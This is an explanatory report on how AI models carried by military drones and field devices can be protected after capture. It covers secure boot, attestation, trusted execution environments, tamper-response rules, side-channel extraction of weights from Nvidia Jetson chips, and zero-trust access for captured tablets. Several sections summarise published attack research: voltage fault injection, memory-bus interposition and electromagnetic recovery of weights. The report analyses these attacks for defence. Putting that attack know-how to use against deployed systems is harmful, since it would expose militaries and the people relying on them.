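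False triggers matter far more when they destroy the drone. In the example with a 10-minute limit, the 13 healthy drones in every hundred that lost their keys could fly again once the crew reloaded the keys. If the same timer set off an explosive charge, the unit would lose all 13 drones, and some might explode beside the people who launched them.

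## Protecting a running model with tamper-resistant hardware

If no trigger fires in time, the enemy gets a working computer with the model's weights decrypted in memory. The processor then determines whether they can copy the weights. Tamper-resistant hardware is meant to keep a captor who can switch on the device from reading the data inside it. Commercial versions hold up fairly well against a technician with a laptop, but university researchers have defeated several, in some cases with equipment that cost under $1,000.

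### Secure boot

A computer starts in stages. The boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the processor, loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the operating system, which starts the AI software. Under secure boot, each stage checks the digital signature of the next one before running it. The device's maker signs the software with a private key that never leaves its premises, and burns a fingerprint of the matching public key into fuses on the chip. If a captor changes a single bit of the bootloader, the signature no longer matches and the start-up halts.

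Secure boot matters most for drones that have to start without an operator. It lets the designer restrict the storage key to signed software. Without it, a captor can load their own operating system, request the key from the chip as the original system would, and copy the weights. The survey *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists bootloader exploits among the attacks on drones and attributes them to missing secure boot.

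The signatures protect only the boot stages that the designers chose to sign. On many boards, the signed stages end at the core of the operating system, so a captor can still add a start-up script to the unsigned files that load afterwards. Signed software can also have flaws, and a captor may reinstall an old version with a known flaw unless the chip records the oldest version it should accept. Secure boot does not help against a default password, because someone who logs in with one is using the genuine software.

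### Attestation

With attestation, a device proves to a remote server what software it is running before the server sends it a storage key. As the device starts, the processor records a fingerprint of each stage of the startup software in a register that later software cannot rewrite. The server sends a random number, and the processor signs it and the fingerprints with a private key that is supposed to stay on the chip. The server checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software, and sends the storage key in a form that only that chip can decrypt. Because the random number is new each time, a captor cannot replay an old answer.

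Attestation improves on a stored credential, which a captor could copy to another computer. But a vehicle that the enemy captures intact and leaves unaltered will pass, because its software is still on the approved list. Attestation identifies the software and the chip it runs on, but not who is holding the device. Headquarters still has to remove lost devices from its list quickly, and jamming blocks this exchange as it would any other method of sending a key by radio.

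### What a Jetson offers and what its buyers leave off

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated from the main operating system and meant to keep code and data secret while in use. The ARM processors in most drones use a version called TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal side that runs Linux and the AI software and a secure side that runs a small separate operating system for handling keys. Intel and AMD offer larger versions for servers. *TEE.fail*, a project page from researchers at Georgia Tech, explains that these aim to give entire virtual machines or GPUs hardware-backed confidentiality and integrity.

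Memory encryption protects data on the wires and chips outside the processor. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it on return, using a key that stays inside the processor. In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton showed that memory chips keep their contents for some time after the power stops, and for minutes if chilled with an upturned can of compressed air. They used this to recover disk-encryption keys from laptops. If the memory is encrypted, an attacker who reads the chips this way gets only ciphertext.

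Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules offer most of these features, but the product maker has to set them up. The company's developer guide describes secure boot based on fuses, a trusted operating system on the secure side, disk encryption and memory encryption. Nvidia ships its developer kits with the secure-boot fuses unburnt, so a kit will start any software loaded onto it, and so will a drone built from one if the maker doesn't burn the fuses. Ukrainian officials said the module they recovered in 2026 had no encryption, which is consistent with a maker who left the default settings unchanged.

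Makers have practical reasons to leave these features off. Burning a fuse is irreversible, and a wrong value can ruin the module. If the maker loses its signing key, it can never update the drones it has already sold. Signing also adds a step to each release, which developers will resent if they change the software every few weeks. The features add nothing to the price of the module, though, and the burden is mostly extra engineering time.

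Even with every security feature enabled, a Jetson protects the model less well than it protects its keys. The trusted operating system runs on the main processor cores, while the model runs on the GPU, which ordinary Linux controls. A captor who finds a flaw in Linux can therefore read the weights without compromising the trusted operating system. Nvidia does sell GPUs that isolate a whole workload. Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, says the first of these, the H100, shipped in 2023. However, the H100 is a data-centre processor, far too large and power-hungry for a small drone.

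### Why designers shield only part of a model

Running the whole model inside the protected area would be simplest, but the area is usually too small. The first Intel processors with such an area had 128 megabytes of protected memory, of which programs could use about 93. A 10-gigabyte language model is more than a hundred times too big to fit. Newer Intel servers have much more protected memory, but on most edge devices the protected area still excludes the GPU. A vision model would then have to run on the main processor, where it may be too slow to follow a moving vehicle.

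Some developers therefore put a few layers in the protected area and leave the rest on the GPU. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues at Peking University tested several such splits in 2024 and found that attackers could steal the models far more successfully than if every layer had been hidden, in large part because of public models. An attacker can download the public model the developer started from, substitute its layers for the hidden ones, and train the combination on a few answers from the device. Ukraine and EdgeRunner AI have both built military models from public ones.

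The alternative is to encrypt only some of the weights. Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *TT-SEAL*, designed such a method for compressed models. Their compression, tensor-train decomposition, replaces a large block of weights with a chain of small blocks, called cores, whose product approximates the original. The method first scores each core by how strongly the model's output and error respond to small changes in it. It then finds how much total importance has to stay secret before an attacker does hardly better than against a fully encrypted model. Finally, it picks the cheapest set of cores that reaches that total:

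```
minimise    number of weights encrypted
subject to  sum of importance scores of encrypted cores ≥ threshold
```

The researchers set the threshold and tested the result by simulating an attack. The simulated attacker had 5,000 small pictures from a standard set of ten classes and could query the model. The attacker trained a substitute model from the answers and any unencrypted weights, then altered pictures until the substitute mislabelled them. The table shows how often the original model also mislabelled the altered pictures when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

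| Network | Share of weights TT-SEAL encrypts | Fooled, most layers readable | Fooled, TT-SEAL | Fooled, fully encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.89% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.92% | 89.4% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| VGG-16 | 6.46% | 15.0% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

The "most layers readable" column shows what leaks when part of a network is unshielded. The researchers kept the first and last layers encrypted in every test, and for ResNet-18, hiding only those two layers gave almost no protection. VGG-16, by contrast, was fooled only 15% of the time with its middle layers exposed, and it mislabels about 8% of unaltered pictures anyway. Because the danger varies so much between networks, a designer cannot use one network's result as a guide to another.

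Compression made the leak worse. When the team applied an older rule for choosing which weights to encrypt, encrypting about half of them was enough to protect an ordinary ResNet-18. On the compressed version, encrypting more than 90% still left the attacker better off than full encryption would have, because compression had packed the same information into fewer numbers. Drone developers also compress their models, so they could easily make the same mistake of relying on the older rule.

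Min and colleagues report that decrypting a fully encrypted ResNet-18 took 58% of the model's running time on their prototype processor, and that selective encryption with TT-SEAL cut the share to 2.76%. Their other ratios suggest they divided the new decryption time by the old, longer running time. Decryption would be about 6% of the new running time, which is still small, and the model would run in less than half the time needed with full encryption. The prototype ran at only 100 megahertz, and its published component list includes no encryption engine. A chip with one would gain less from selective encryption.

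The security result is narrower than the speed result. The researchers measured only how well an attacker could create images that fool the model. They did not test whether the readable 95% of the weights would reveal training data or make a usable copy. Their attacker filled in the hidden weights with random numbers, but an attacker who knew the public starting model could probably do better. The design also assumes that nobody can reach inside the chip, where the key is.

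### Attacks on the chip and its memory

An attacker can break into a device by voltage fault injection, which means cutting the processor's supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second so that it skips or garbles an instruction. If that instruction was meant to reject a bad signature, the device starts software it should have refused. In 2021 Otto Bittner and colleagues in Berlin used the technique on Nvidia's Tegra X2, the chip in the Jetson TX2 board and in some cars. They re-enabled a factory test program that Nvidia had disabled with fuses and used it to run their own code with the highest privileges, bypassing both secure boot and the trusted execution environment.

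The experiment shows that fuses and signatures can all be in place and still fail against someone with the board on a bench. It does not show that the Orin, which is two generations newer than the X2, has the same weakness. Some flaws take much less skill to exploit. In 2018 hobbyists published a programming error in the boot ROM of the still older Tegra X1 that let anyone with a USB cable run their own code. Nvidia could not repair the chips it had already sold, because the boot ROM cannot be changed. A drone can therefore lose its protection years after it leaves the factory because of a flaw its owner cannot patch. Researchers have also tried fault injection on drone flight controllers, as in *Glitch in the Sky* (2026).

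Memory encryption faces a different attack, TEE.fail, which is the work behind the Georgia Tech page. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that it uses a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records all the traffic. The TEE.fail team built their setup from ordinary electronics for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. According to SC World, the attack works because Intel and AMD chips use deterministic memory encryption, meaning the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats. By watching the processor do cryptographic work on known inputs, the researchers could tell which values it was using and reconstruct the secret key.

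They extracted keys from the current Intel and AMD environments, including secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker who has an attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. SecurityWeek notes that the same keys undermined the protection on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, so an attacker could run AI workloads without isolation. A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, a similar attack on older DDR4 memory. Their device, which cost about $50, behaved normally during the start-up checks. When a switch was flipped, it redirected protected memory addresses to places the attacker could read or change.

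Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. Model weights are unusually exposed to this kind of observation because a model reads the same numbers from the same addresses every time it runs.

The manufacturers do not dispute these results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers compromised encrypted data on running machines and adds that the company plans no fix, because "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for the product. SC World reports that Intel does not plan one either. This position is reasonable for their main customers. A bank that rents a cloud server worries about other tenants and the provider's software, and trusts guards to notice anyone opening the case. In a captured command post, however, the enemy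 can carry out the physical attacks that the manufacturers exclude, so an army should not count such a server's trusted execution environment as protection against an enemy laboratory.

*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), a paper on the theft of military models, argues that existing defences for AI models come from civilian settings and rest on assumptions that don't hold for the threats NATO faces.

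Bus attacks normally require the attacker to switch a server off to insert a device into its memory slots, which clears the data key. If the server needs an officer's passphrase to restart, the captor cannot recover that key. The attack still works against a server that restarts by itself. It also works against one that fetches its key from headquarters after attestation, because the captor can use the extracted attestation key to request the storage key from their own computer. Small boards are harder to attack this way because manufacturers solder their memory in place, leaving no slot to use. A laboratory can still remove soldered chips or record the processor's electromagnetic emissions, but that takes more skill.

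### The Pentagon's anti-tamper rules

Military programmes are supposed to go beyond the protection commercial chips provide. The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended in 2020) defines anti-tamper as engineering to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, the technology whose loss would erode a US military advantage. The office that runs the programme lists the methods as deter, impede, detect and respond. The department's *What Is Anti Tamper* defines impeding as delaying the attacker, and responding as acting once the system detects them, for example by erasing a key.

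The directive covers urgent wartime purchases and exports as well as ordinary programmes. Officials in a programme with critical information write an anti-tamper plan, and people from outside the programme evaluate the protection. But the policy calls only for "cost-effective, risk-based protections", with anti-tamper "when warranted", so the programme's officials have to judge whether a drone's model needs anti-tamper protection.

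A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), gives them the terms to do so. A trained model could qualify as a software algorithm. Officials weigh the consequence of losing it against its exposure. The consequence is measured partly by the time and money the United States would need to regain its advantage, and exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the item. For a model on an attritable drone, that likelihood is close to certain. Losing a detector of common tanks may matter little, but losing a model that recognises a new submarine by a signature that took years to collect may be serious.

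The same instruction requires equivalent protection wherever the same critical information appears. If a programme copies a detector from an expensive surveillance aircraft into a cheap drone, the detector needs equivalent protection on the drone. The enemy will look for the model where it is easiest to get, so programmes should give this rule heavy weight when deciding what to load. The rule also gives programme managers an incentive to decide that a model isn't critical.

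### What Congress has required

Neither of those documents mentions model weights. Congress covered them in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the department's AI systems, which it defines to include trained weights, source code and training data. The framework must address tampering and the "unintended exposure or theft" of systems or data. Contractors must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. The Secretary must then write the requirements into contracts.

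The section would apply to much of what a forward device holds, but it does not mention capture. The contract rules bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. They could require a company to build secure boot into a drone, but they do not say so explicitly, and the company no longer controls the drone once a platoon owns it. Congress also told the Secretary to give priority to the most capable systems, which suggests a focus on large language models in data centres rather than a seven-megabyte vehicle detector.

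The section requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment, and to tailor the rules to the technology concerned. Officials can read that as permission to exempt cheap drones, or as a reason to require only the protections already on the chip. The department had to update Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, but the law does not require the update to be public. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) separately required a security policy for the department's AI by the same date, and a report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026.

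The proposals that followed deal mainly with reporting. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would create a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. A Senate bill would make the theft or exfiltration of model weights a reportable incident in contracts for frontier models. If lawmakers applied a similar rule to drones, the Pentagon would at least have to count the models it loses. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's monthly briefing, reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. On 17 November the two chambers' committee staffs were still negotiating a compromise.

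### Whether a cheap drone should have it

Most of the cost of anti-tamper is in design and testing, so the price per drone depends on how many drones share the design. Suppose, for illustration, that a protected computer module costs $5 million to design and evaluate:

```
$5,000,000 ÷   1,000 drones = $5,000 each
$5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 drones =    $50 each
```

Adding $5,000 would raise the price of a Dive-LD, at about $2.5 million, by 0.2%, and that of a $35,000 LUCAS by 14%. For a $300 drone like the Molniya, even $50 would add a sixth to the price, before the cost of parts. A standard module used by many programmes would spread the cost furthest, but a laboratory that learned to open one could open them all.

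The strongest case for paying for tamper-resistant hardware comes from a Norwegian survey of research on protecting small unmanned devices from skilled adversaries, *Security for Autonomous and Unmanned Devices* (Strand and Wiik, 2022). It concluded that tamper protection is crucial for stored data and for the keys a device uses to communicate, because encryption keys have to be stored somewhere. It also found much of the literature immature. An earlier report from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, *Kryptografisk sikring av autonome og ubemannede enheter*, found so little published work on the subject that it had to extend its search to sensor networks and household devices.

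According to Strand and Wiik, cryptography can secure the rest of the network if tamper protection can stop an adversary from controlling a device immediately after capture. Protection that lasts a few hours could be enough for that purpose, since headquarters needs only the time to notice the loss and cancel the device's keys. Nobody can cancel the model weights on the captured device, so the hardware would have to protect them for as long as they stay useful.

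Active tamper protection also makes a device less reliable. *Towards autonomous physical security defenses using machine learning* notes that existing designs stop only limited kinds of attack, and that their fixed responses can disable a working system. It proposes using machine learning to make the responses more selective, which might reduce false alarms but would add another component that needs power and testing.

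For the cheapest drones, a sensible minimum is to encrypt each drive with its own key, burn the secure-boot fuses and turn on the module's built-in memory encryption. This would stop a frontline technician from copying the model and make copying harder for a laboratory. Sensors that detect an opened case, and the batteries to power them, make more sense on vehicles like the Dive-LD, which may spend days adrift and can easily carry the weight. If a model would still be worth stealing after a year in an enemy laboratory, no protection affordable on a $300 drone is likely to keep it secret, and the programme should load a less sensitive one.

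## Reading model weights from a captured chip

If a drone's maker encrypts the drive, burns the secure-boot fuses and turns on memory encryption, and all three protections hold, a captor can switch the drone on and watch it detect vehicles but cannot copy the weights. However, the chip still uses the weights to process every picture, and its power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Engineers call this unintended leakage a side channel. Researchers have used side channels to recover keys from smart cards since the 1990s, and some now apply the same methods to neural networks. In published experiments, they have recovered the structure of large networks almost perfectly, but only a tiny fraction of the weights.

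A captor has reason to try a side-channel attack only when easier methods fail. Copying the weights from an unencrypted module, like the ones Ukrainian officials described, takes seconds. Side channels therefore matter mainly for well-protected devices whose models are worth months of laboratory work.

### Recovering the structure

Hyperparameters include the settings that define a network's structure, or architecture. Someone who has only the structure still lacks the weights, the values the network needs to do its task.

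*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers a model's structure but not its weights. The researchers tested it on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs models on cameras and similar devices. Each layer leaves a pattern in the chip's emissions that depends on the layer's settings. For each layer, the researchers ran about 5,500 possible combinations of settings on the same kind of chip and kept the one whose emissions best matched those of the unknown model. They worked through the layers in order, because a layer's emissions also depend on the data it receives from earlier ones. Each layer took about three hours, so a 28-layer network would take three and a half days, and the largest one they tested, with 242 layers, about a month.

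Across 18 public models, the method got 99.91% of the settings right on average. One of its few mistakes was to count 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. The method does not recover the weights, which the paper lists as a limitation. An article based on the university's press release, Shipman (2024), *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models*, reports that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy", which could be mistaken for a claim that it produces a working copy. The method also had trouble with layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers. To find the second source, the researchers had to set weights in the target model to zero, and they did not show how a captor could do that. This failed for one type of combining layer, so they assumed that the attacker would guess correctly.

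Many captors will not need such an elaborate method, because developers often start from a public architecture. Russia's V2U drone, for example, reportedly uses YOLOv5. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, showed that one recording of a Jetson Nano's emissions is enough to tell which of 15 well-known vision networks it is running. They made the task easier by slowing the processor to 76 megahertz and developing and testing the method on the same board. Even so, designers should assume an enemy laboratory can learn a model's structure.

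### How a running total reveals a weight

Each layer adds up many products of inputs and weights. The chip cannot finish such a long sum in one step, so it keeps a running total:

```
new total = old total + weight × input
```

When the new total replaces the old one inside the processor, some of the bits that store it change from 0 to 1 or back, and each change uses a little energy. A captor who knows the old total and the input can calculate how many bits would change for each possible weight, and compare these predictions with the measured emissions.

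Suppose the old total is 3 and the weight is 1, 2 or 3. If the total goes from 3 (0011 in binary) to 5 (0101), two bits change.

| Possible weight | New total, input 2 | Bits that change | New total, input 1 | Bits that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

With an input of 2, the analyst cannot tell a weight of 1 from a weight of 3, because both change two bits. A second measurement with an input of 1 separates them, and the two measurements together identify any of the three weights. Real measurements are much noisier, because the chip does many other things at the same time. The analyst therefore needs thousands or millions of recordings, called traces, each made with a different known input. The best candidate is the weight whose predictions match the traces most closely overall.

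Working on one weight at a time makes the search manageable. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and a 16-bit weight has about 35,000 in the range where most trained weights fall. Guessing two 16-bit weights together would mean testing more than a billion combinations. After recovering one weight, the analyst can calculate the next running total and move on to the next weight, and eventually to the next layer, so a mistake can cause errors in the weights that follow.

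### BarraCUDA

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU by this method. They attacked two Nvidia modules, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano is a small member of the Orin family, which Ukrainian investigators have found in Russian weapons. They assume an attacker who knows the network's structure, can open the device and hold a probe close to the electronics, and has an identical device to practise on. The captured device must work normally and process a very large number of inputs that the attacker knows. If the weights are 8-bit, the attacker must be able to choose the inputs.

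| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, a public image classifier with about 5.3 million parameters, so even the larger result covers less than 0.2% of the network. The researchers had filled the network with random numbers instead of trained weights, which later turned out to matter.

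The researchers stopped after one layer on the Orin Nano because, from the second layer on, each running total takes in four weights at once, leaving about 4.3 billion combinations to test. An attacker can avoid this by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so that only one weight affects the total. This is easy in the first layer, where the attacker supplies the inputs. In deeper layers the inputs are the results of earlier layers, and the researchers left open whether an attacker could control them well enough.

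Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which the owner of a captured drone cannot do. BarraCUDA suggests shielding the chip, adding electrical noise or shuffling the order of the multiplications. Shuffling would slow the model down, which could be a serious drawback for a drone following a moving vehicle.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) later recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network on the Orin Nano. GPUs run their work in groups of 32 parallel threads, and several threads in a group use the same weight at the same time. *Kraken* predicted the emissions of the whole group instead of a single thread, and needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight, where the earlier attack had needed up to millions. One set of traces can serve many weights. The chip was also running faster than in the earlier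 attack and using its specialised matrix units, which most modern models use. But the researchers still attacked only the first layer and set most of the inputs to zero.

The same team pointed an antenna at a desktop graphics card running a small language model and detected leakage from a metre away through glass. They call this part of the work exploratory. A captor holding the device gains little from measuring at a distance, but the result is a reason to control who can place equipment near a command post's server.

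### The cost for a whole detector

Small vision networks have a few million weights. The Orin Nano and Jetson Nano results suggest the following cost for a detector with three million:

```
3,000,000 weights × 5 to 6 minutes = 15 to 18 million minutes
on one machine                     ≈ 29 to 34 years
on 1,000 machines                  ≈ 10 to 13 days
```

The work divides easily among machines, and the captor needs to collect the traces only once. At about $2 an hour for a rented graphics processor, the computing would cost $500,000 to $600,000, which an intelligence service could afford for an important model. BarraCUDA similarly concludes that a full extraction was beyond its research team's resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

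This calculation assumes that the last weight is as easy to recover as the first. The researchers also expected the number of traces needed to stay the same in deeper layers, but three of them later co-wrote a paper that found it does not.

### Why deeper layers are harder

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with a noiseless probe that shows exactly how many bits change at each step. They counted the traces this attacker needs to build a copy of the model as accurate as the original. For comparison, they ran the same kind of attack on AES, the standard encryption algorithm.

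| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, for comparison | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces the attack needed grew exponentially with depth, while the number of weights made little difference. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. ResNet-18 is almost the same size as VGG-11, but the attack on it failed in the second-to-last layer even with ten times as many traces as VGG-11 had needed. That attempt took about 2,400 GPU hours, worth more than $5,000.

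Part of the explanation is that a network discards information. It turns millions of pictures into a few labels, so the numbers reaching its deeper layers vary less, and many are zero. The attack needs varied inputs to tell one candidate weight from another. If an input is always zero, its weight never affects the total, so no number of traces will reveal it. Realistic pictures worked better than random ones in the simulations because they kept more variety in the deeper layers. A captor would therefore want pictures similar to those the model was trained on. For a drone, these would be aerial images of the right kind of terrain and vehicles.

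Rounding causes the other difficulty. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant decimal digits. Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 1 and the true weight is 0.5. The next possible weight is about 0.5005. The exact totals for these two weights would be 8.5 and 8.5005, but the chip stores both as 8.5, because the next number it can represent is about 8.508. The two weights then leave identical traces. Such collisions become more common as the total grows, and for weights late in a long sum they happen almost every time. In a cipher, by contrast, a small change in the key scrambles the result by design. Even 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

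Real probes also pick up noise. Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it reproduced the BarraCUDA results, and estimated that the noise was about 50 times larger than the strongest possible signal. They then attacked an EfficientNet-B0 with trained weights. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second's. The matching simulation of BarraCUDA had recovered about 86% and 76%, but it used random weights and corrected every earlier mistake before continuing. A real captor could not make those corrections without already knowing the weights.

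More traces take longer to collect, and also longer to analyse because the computer compares each guess with every trace. If a detector needed a hundred times as many traces as the Orin Nano experiment, collection would take 100 days, and a thousand machines would need almost three years for the analysis. A real detector may take even longer, since those in the TPUXtract tests had 104 to 242 layers, although that count includes layers without weights.

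The researchers know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They doubt that better probes and more traces would be enough, and think attackers will need new techniques. One alternative they mention uses emissions to tell whether individual neurons are active, instead of reading the weights directly. State laboratories may have unpublished methods, so the lack of a public success is only weak evidence about what they can do.

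The largest gap in this evidence concerns 8-bit weights. The simulations used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the researchers say that models using integers might be easier to attack. Developers often convert models to 8-bit integers for small devices, and the Edge TPU accepts only 8-bit models. Integer totals do not lose small differences the way floating-point totals do, and each weight has far fewer possible values. A detector on a drone may therefore be easier to extract than the simulated networks, although the four-weights-at-once problem would remain on an Orin.

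### An approximate copy is much cheaper

A captor rarely needs the exact value of every weight. In the simulations, a copy of the small classifier made from 5,000 noise-free traces matched the original's 84.45% accuracy, even though many of its weights were slightly wrong. The rounding that keeps the attacker from recovering a weight exactly also makes the error harmless, because later additions round the difference away. Many networks also replace negative results with zero, which removes errors in those results. In one late layer of VGG-11, the attack got many weights wrong because their inputs were always zero, but those zero inputs also kept the errors from affecting the copy's answers.

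In a few runs, the attack made the more serious error of recovering all the weights for one class with the wrong sign, so the copy consistently misclassified pictures of that class. A handful of labelled pictures was enough to reveal the error, and reversing the signs corrected it.

Qaiss and colleagues also tested whether an approximate copy of a model is accurate enough to help someone fool the original. They altered pictures until the copy mislabelled them, changing each colour value by at most 5 out of 255, and then showed the pictures to the original. Pictures made with the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original about as often as pictures made with an exact copy, and more often than pictures made with a separate model the researchers had trained on the same kind of data. For a captor who wants to hide vehicles from the drones still in service, the approximate copy would be about as useful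 as an exact one.

A captor who ran out of time halfway through the attack would still gain something from a partial copy. The researchers kept the early layers that the attack had recovered and retrained the rest on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to match the original model's accuracy, and the better their altered pictures fooled the original.

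These savings depend on clean measurements. When the researchers added modest noise to the small classifier's traces, an approximate copy needed about 200,000 traces. At four times that noise, 800,000 were not enough, and they estimated that the noise from real equipment would be more than 50 times higher than this second level. With published methods, a captor could not obtain even a useful approximate copy of a trained network this way. Training an imitation on the running device's answers would be easier.

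### The attack needs a device that still works

All of these attacks measure the chip while it runs the model, so they stop working once the device can no longer decrypt its weights. This is the most important limit for a defender, because erasing the key in time ends the attack however good the captor's laboratory is.

The Orin Nano experiment needed up to three million traces, collected over one day at about 35 a second. At that pace, a captor would have about 21,000 traces after ten minutes. The improved attack usually needed at least 100,000 to recover first-layer weights, so erasure within ten minutes would probably protect even the first layer. To attack the chip at the crash site, the captor would also need the probe, the recording equipment and a prepared practice device there. In practice, soldiers have to carry the drone to a laboratory, and any key held only in volatile memory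 is lost if the battery runs flat on the way.

The risk is greatest for a device that unlocks itself whenever someone connects power, as an underwater vehicle may have to. An enemy who captures such a device can power it and collect traces for months. An underwater vehicle is also more likely than a cheap drone to carry a model worth extracting.

Erasing the key protects a network's structure less well than its weights. The method for telling 15 networks apart needed only one trace, and Kurian and colleagues also used a single recording of the unknown model. A captor who records the device for a few seconds before it erases its key may therefore learn what kind of network it ran. This reveals little if the architecture is public, but an unusual one could help the enemy's engineers.

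## Cutting a captured device off from the network

A captor who cannot read a device's storage or copy its model may still be able to use the device. A tablet that friendly servers recognise can request data held on machines far from the front, and the tablet's encryption does not protect those machines. The owner can stop this by making the servers reject the tablet. That can take seconds if someone has noticed the loss and every unit is connected to the network, but much longer if some units are not.

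### Captured tablets in Ukraine

In August 2023, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that Russian military intelligence had tried to enter the Ukrainian armed forces' system for exchanging combat data. It concluded that the attackers had captured Ukrainian tablets on the battlefield and planned to abuse the tablets' existing access and spread malware. Investigators identified nearly ten samples of software designed to extract information from the system. They blamed Sandworm, a hacker group that Western governments also link to Russian military intelligence. The Kyiv Independent dates the announcement to 8 August and notes that the SBU did not disclose when the attempts took place.

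On 31 August 2023, the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint report on malware that infects Android devices. The US edition, CISA's *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), describes programs that keep a hidden connection to an infected device and regularly collect and send out data, including data from apps that only the Ukrainian military uses. The British edition, NCSC's *Infamous Chisel*, lists tools for recording traffic and scanning the network around the device, which an attacker could use to find other machines to attack.

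The allied report is good evidence that Sandworm targeted the Ukrainian military's Android devices. The SBU claims that captured tablets were the main way in, which is plausible because a captured tablet already has a working account and a file from a known tablet is less likely to arouse suspicion. The SBU says it blocked the attempts, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian hackers try to extract battle plans from Ukrainian soldiers' devices* (2023), which relays a CNN report, says it is unclear how far the hacking succeeded.

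### One request under zero trust

Many networks check a device when it joins and then let it reach most of their servers. Anyone who captures the device can then reach those servers too. Zero trust is a security design in which servers check each request instead of trusting a device because it is on the network. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes zero trust as starting from the idea that networks are always at risk.

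Suppose a lieutenant uses a tablet to request a minefield map layer from a brigade server. The table traces the request through a typical system and shows how far a captor would get with the same tablet if it were unlocked.

| Step | What happens | With a captured, unlocked tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The tablet's security chip signs a random number from the server with a private key | Passes until headquarters blocks the tablet |
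| User identity | The server checks that the lieutenant has recently used his card and PIN | Passes until the login expires |
| Device health | The tablet reports its software and settings, which attestation can back with a signature | Passes if the captor has changed nothing, but new malicious software may fail |
| Policy decision | A policy server compares the lieutenant's role, unit and clearance with the rules for that layer | Passes for anything the lieutenant normally needs |
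| Access | A gateway opens that one layer for a few minutes | The captor gets the layer and has to ask again for anything else |
| Log entry | The server records the user, the device, the layer, the time and the decision | Each request leaves a record |

In this example, the captor gets the minefield data because nothing distinguishes him from the lieutenant, but he cannot get much else. If the server holds 400 layers and the lieutenant's role covers 12, the captor can reach 3% of them. Headquarters can also see in the log which layers he opened, so the staff know which plans to change.

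If an enemy seizes a tablet while its owner is logged in, a check at login alone does not help. The NSA's 2026 instructions for the Pentagon's zero-trust programme call for continuous authentication of users, devices and applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*. The article quotes Brian Soby, technical chief of AppOmni, which sells security software, as saying that evaluation "has to happen after login, not just at login". His point also applies to captured devices. A server could detect that a tablet has crossed the front line, or that it is requesting fifty layers a minute. A patient captor who requests only what the lieutenant would have requested is much harder to spot.

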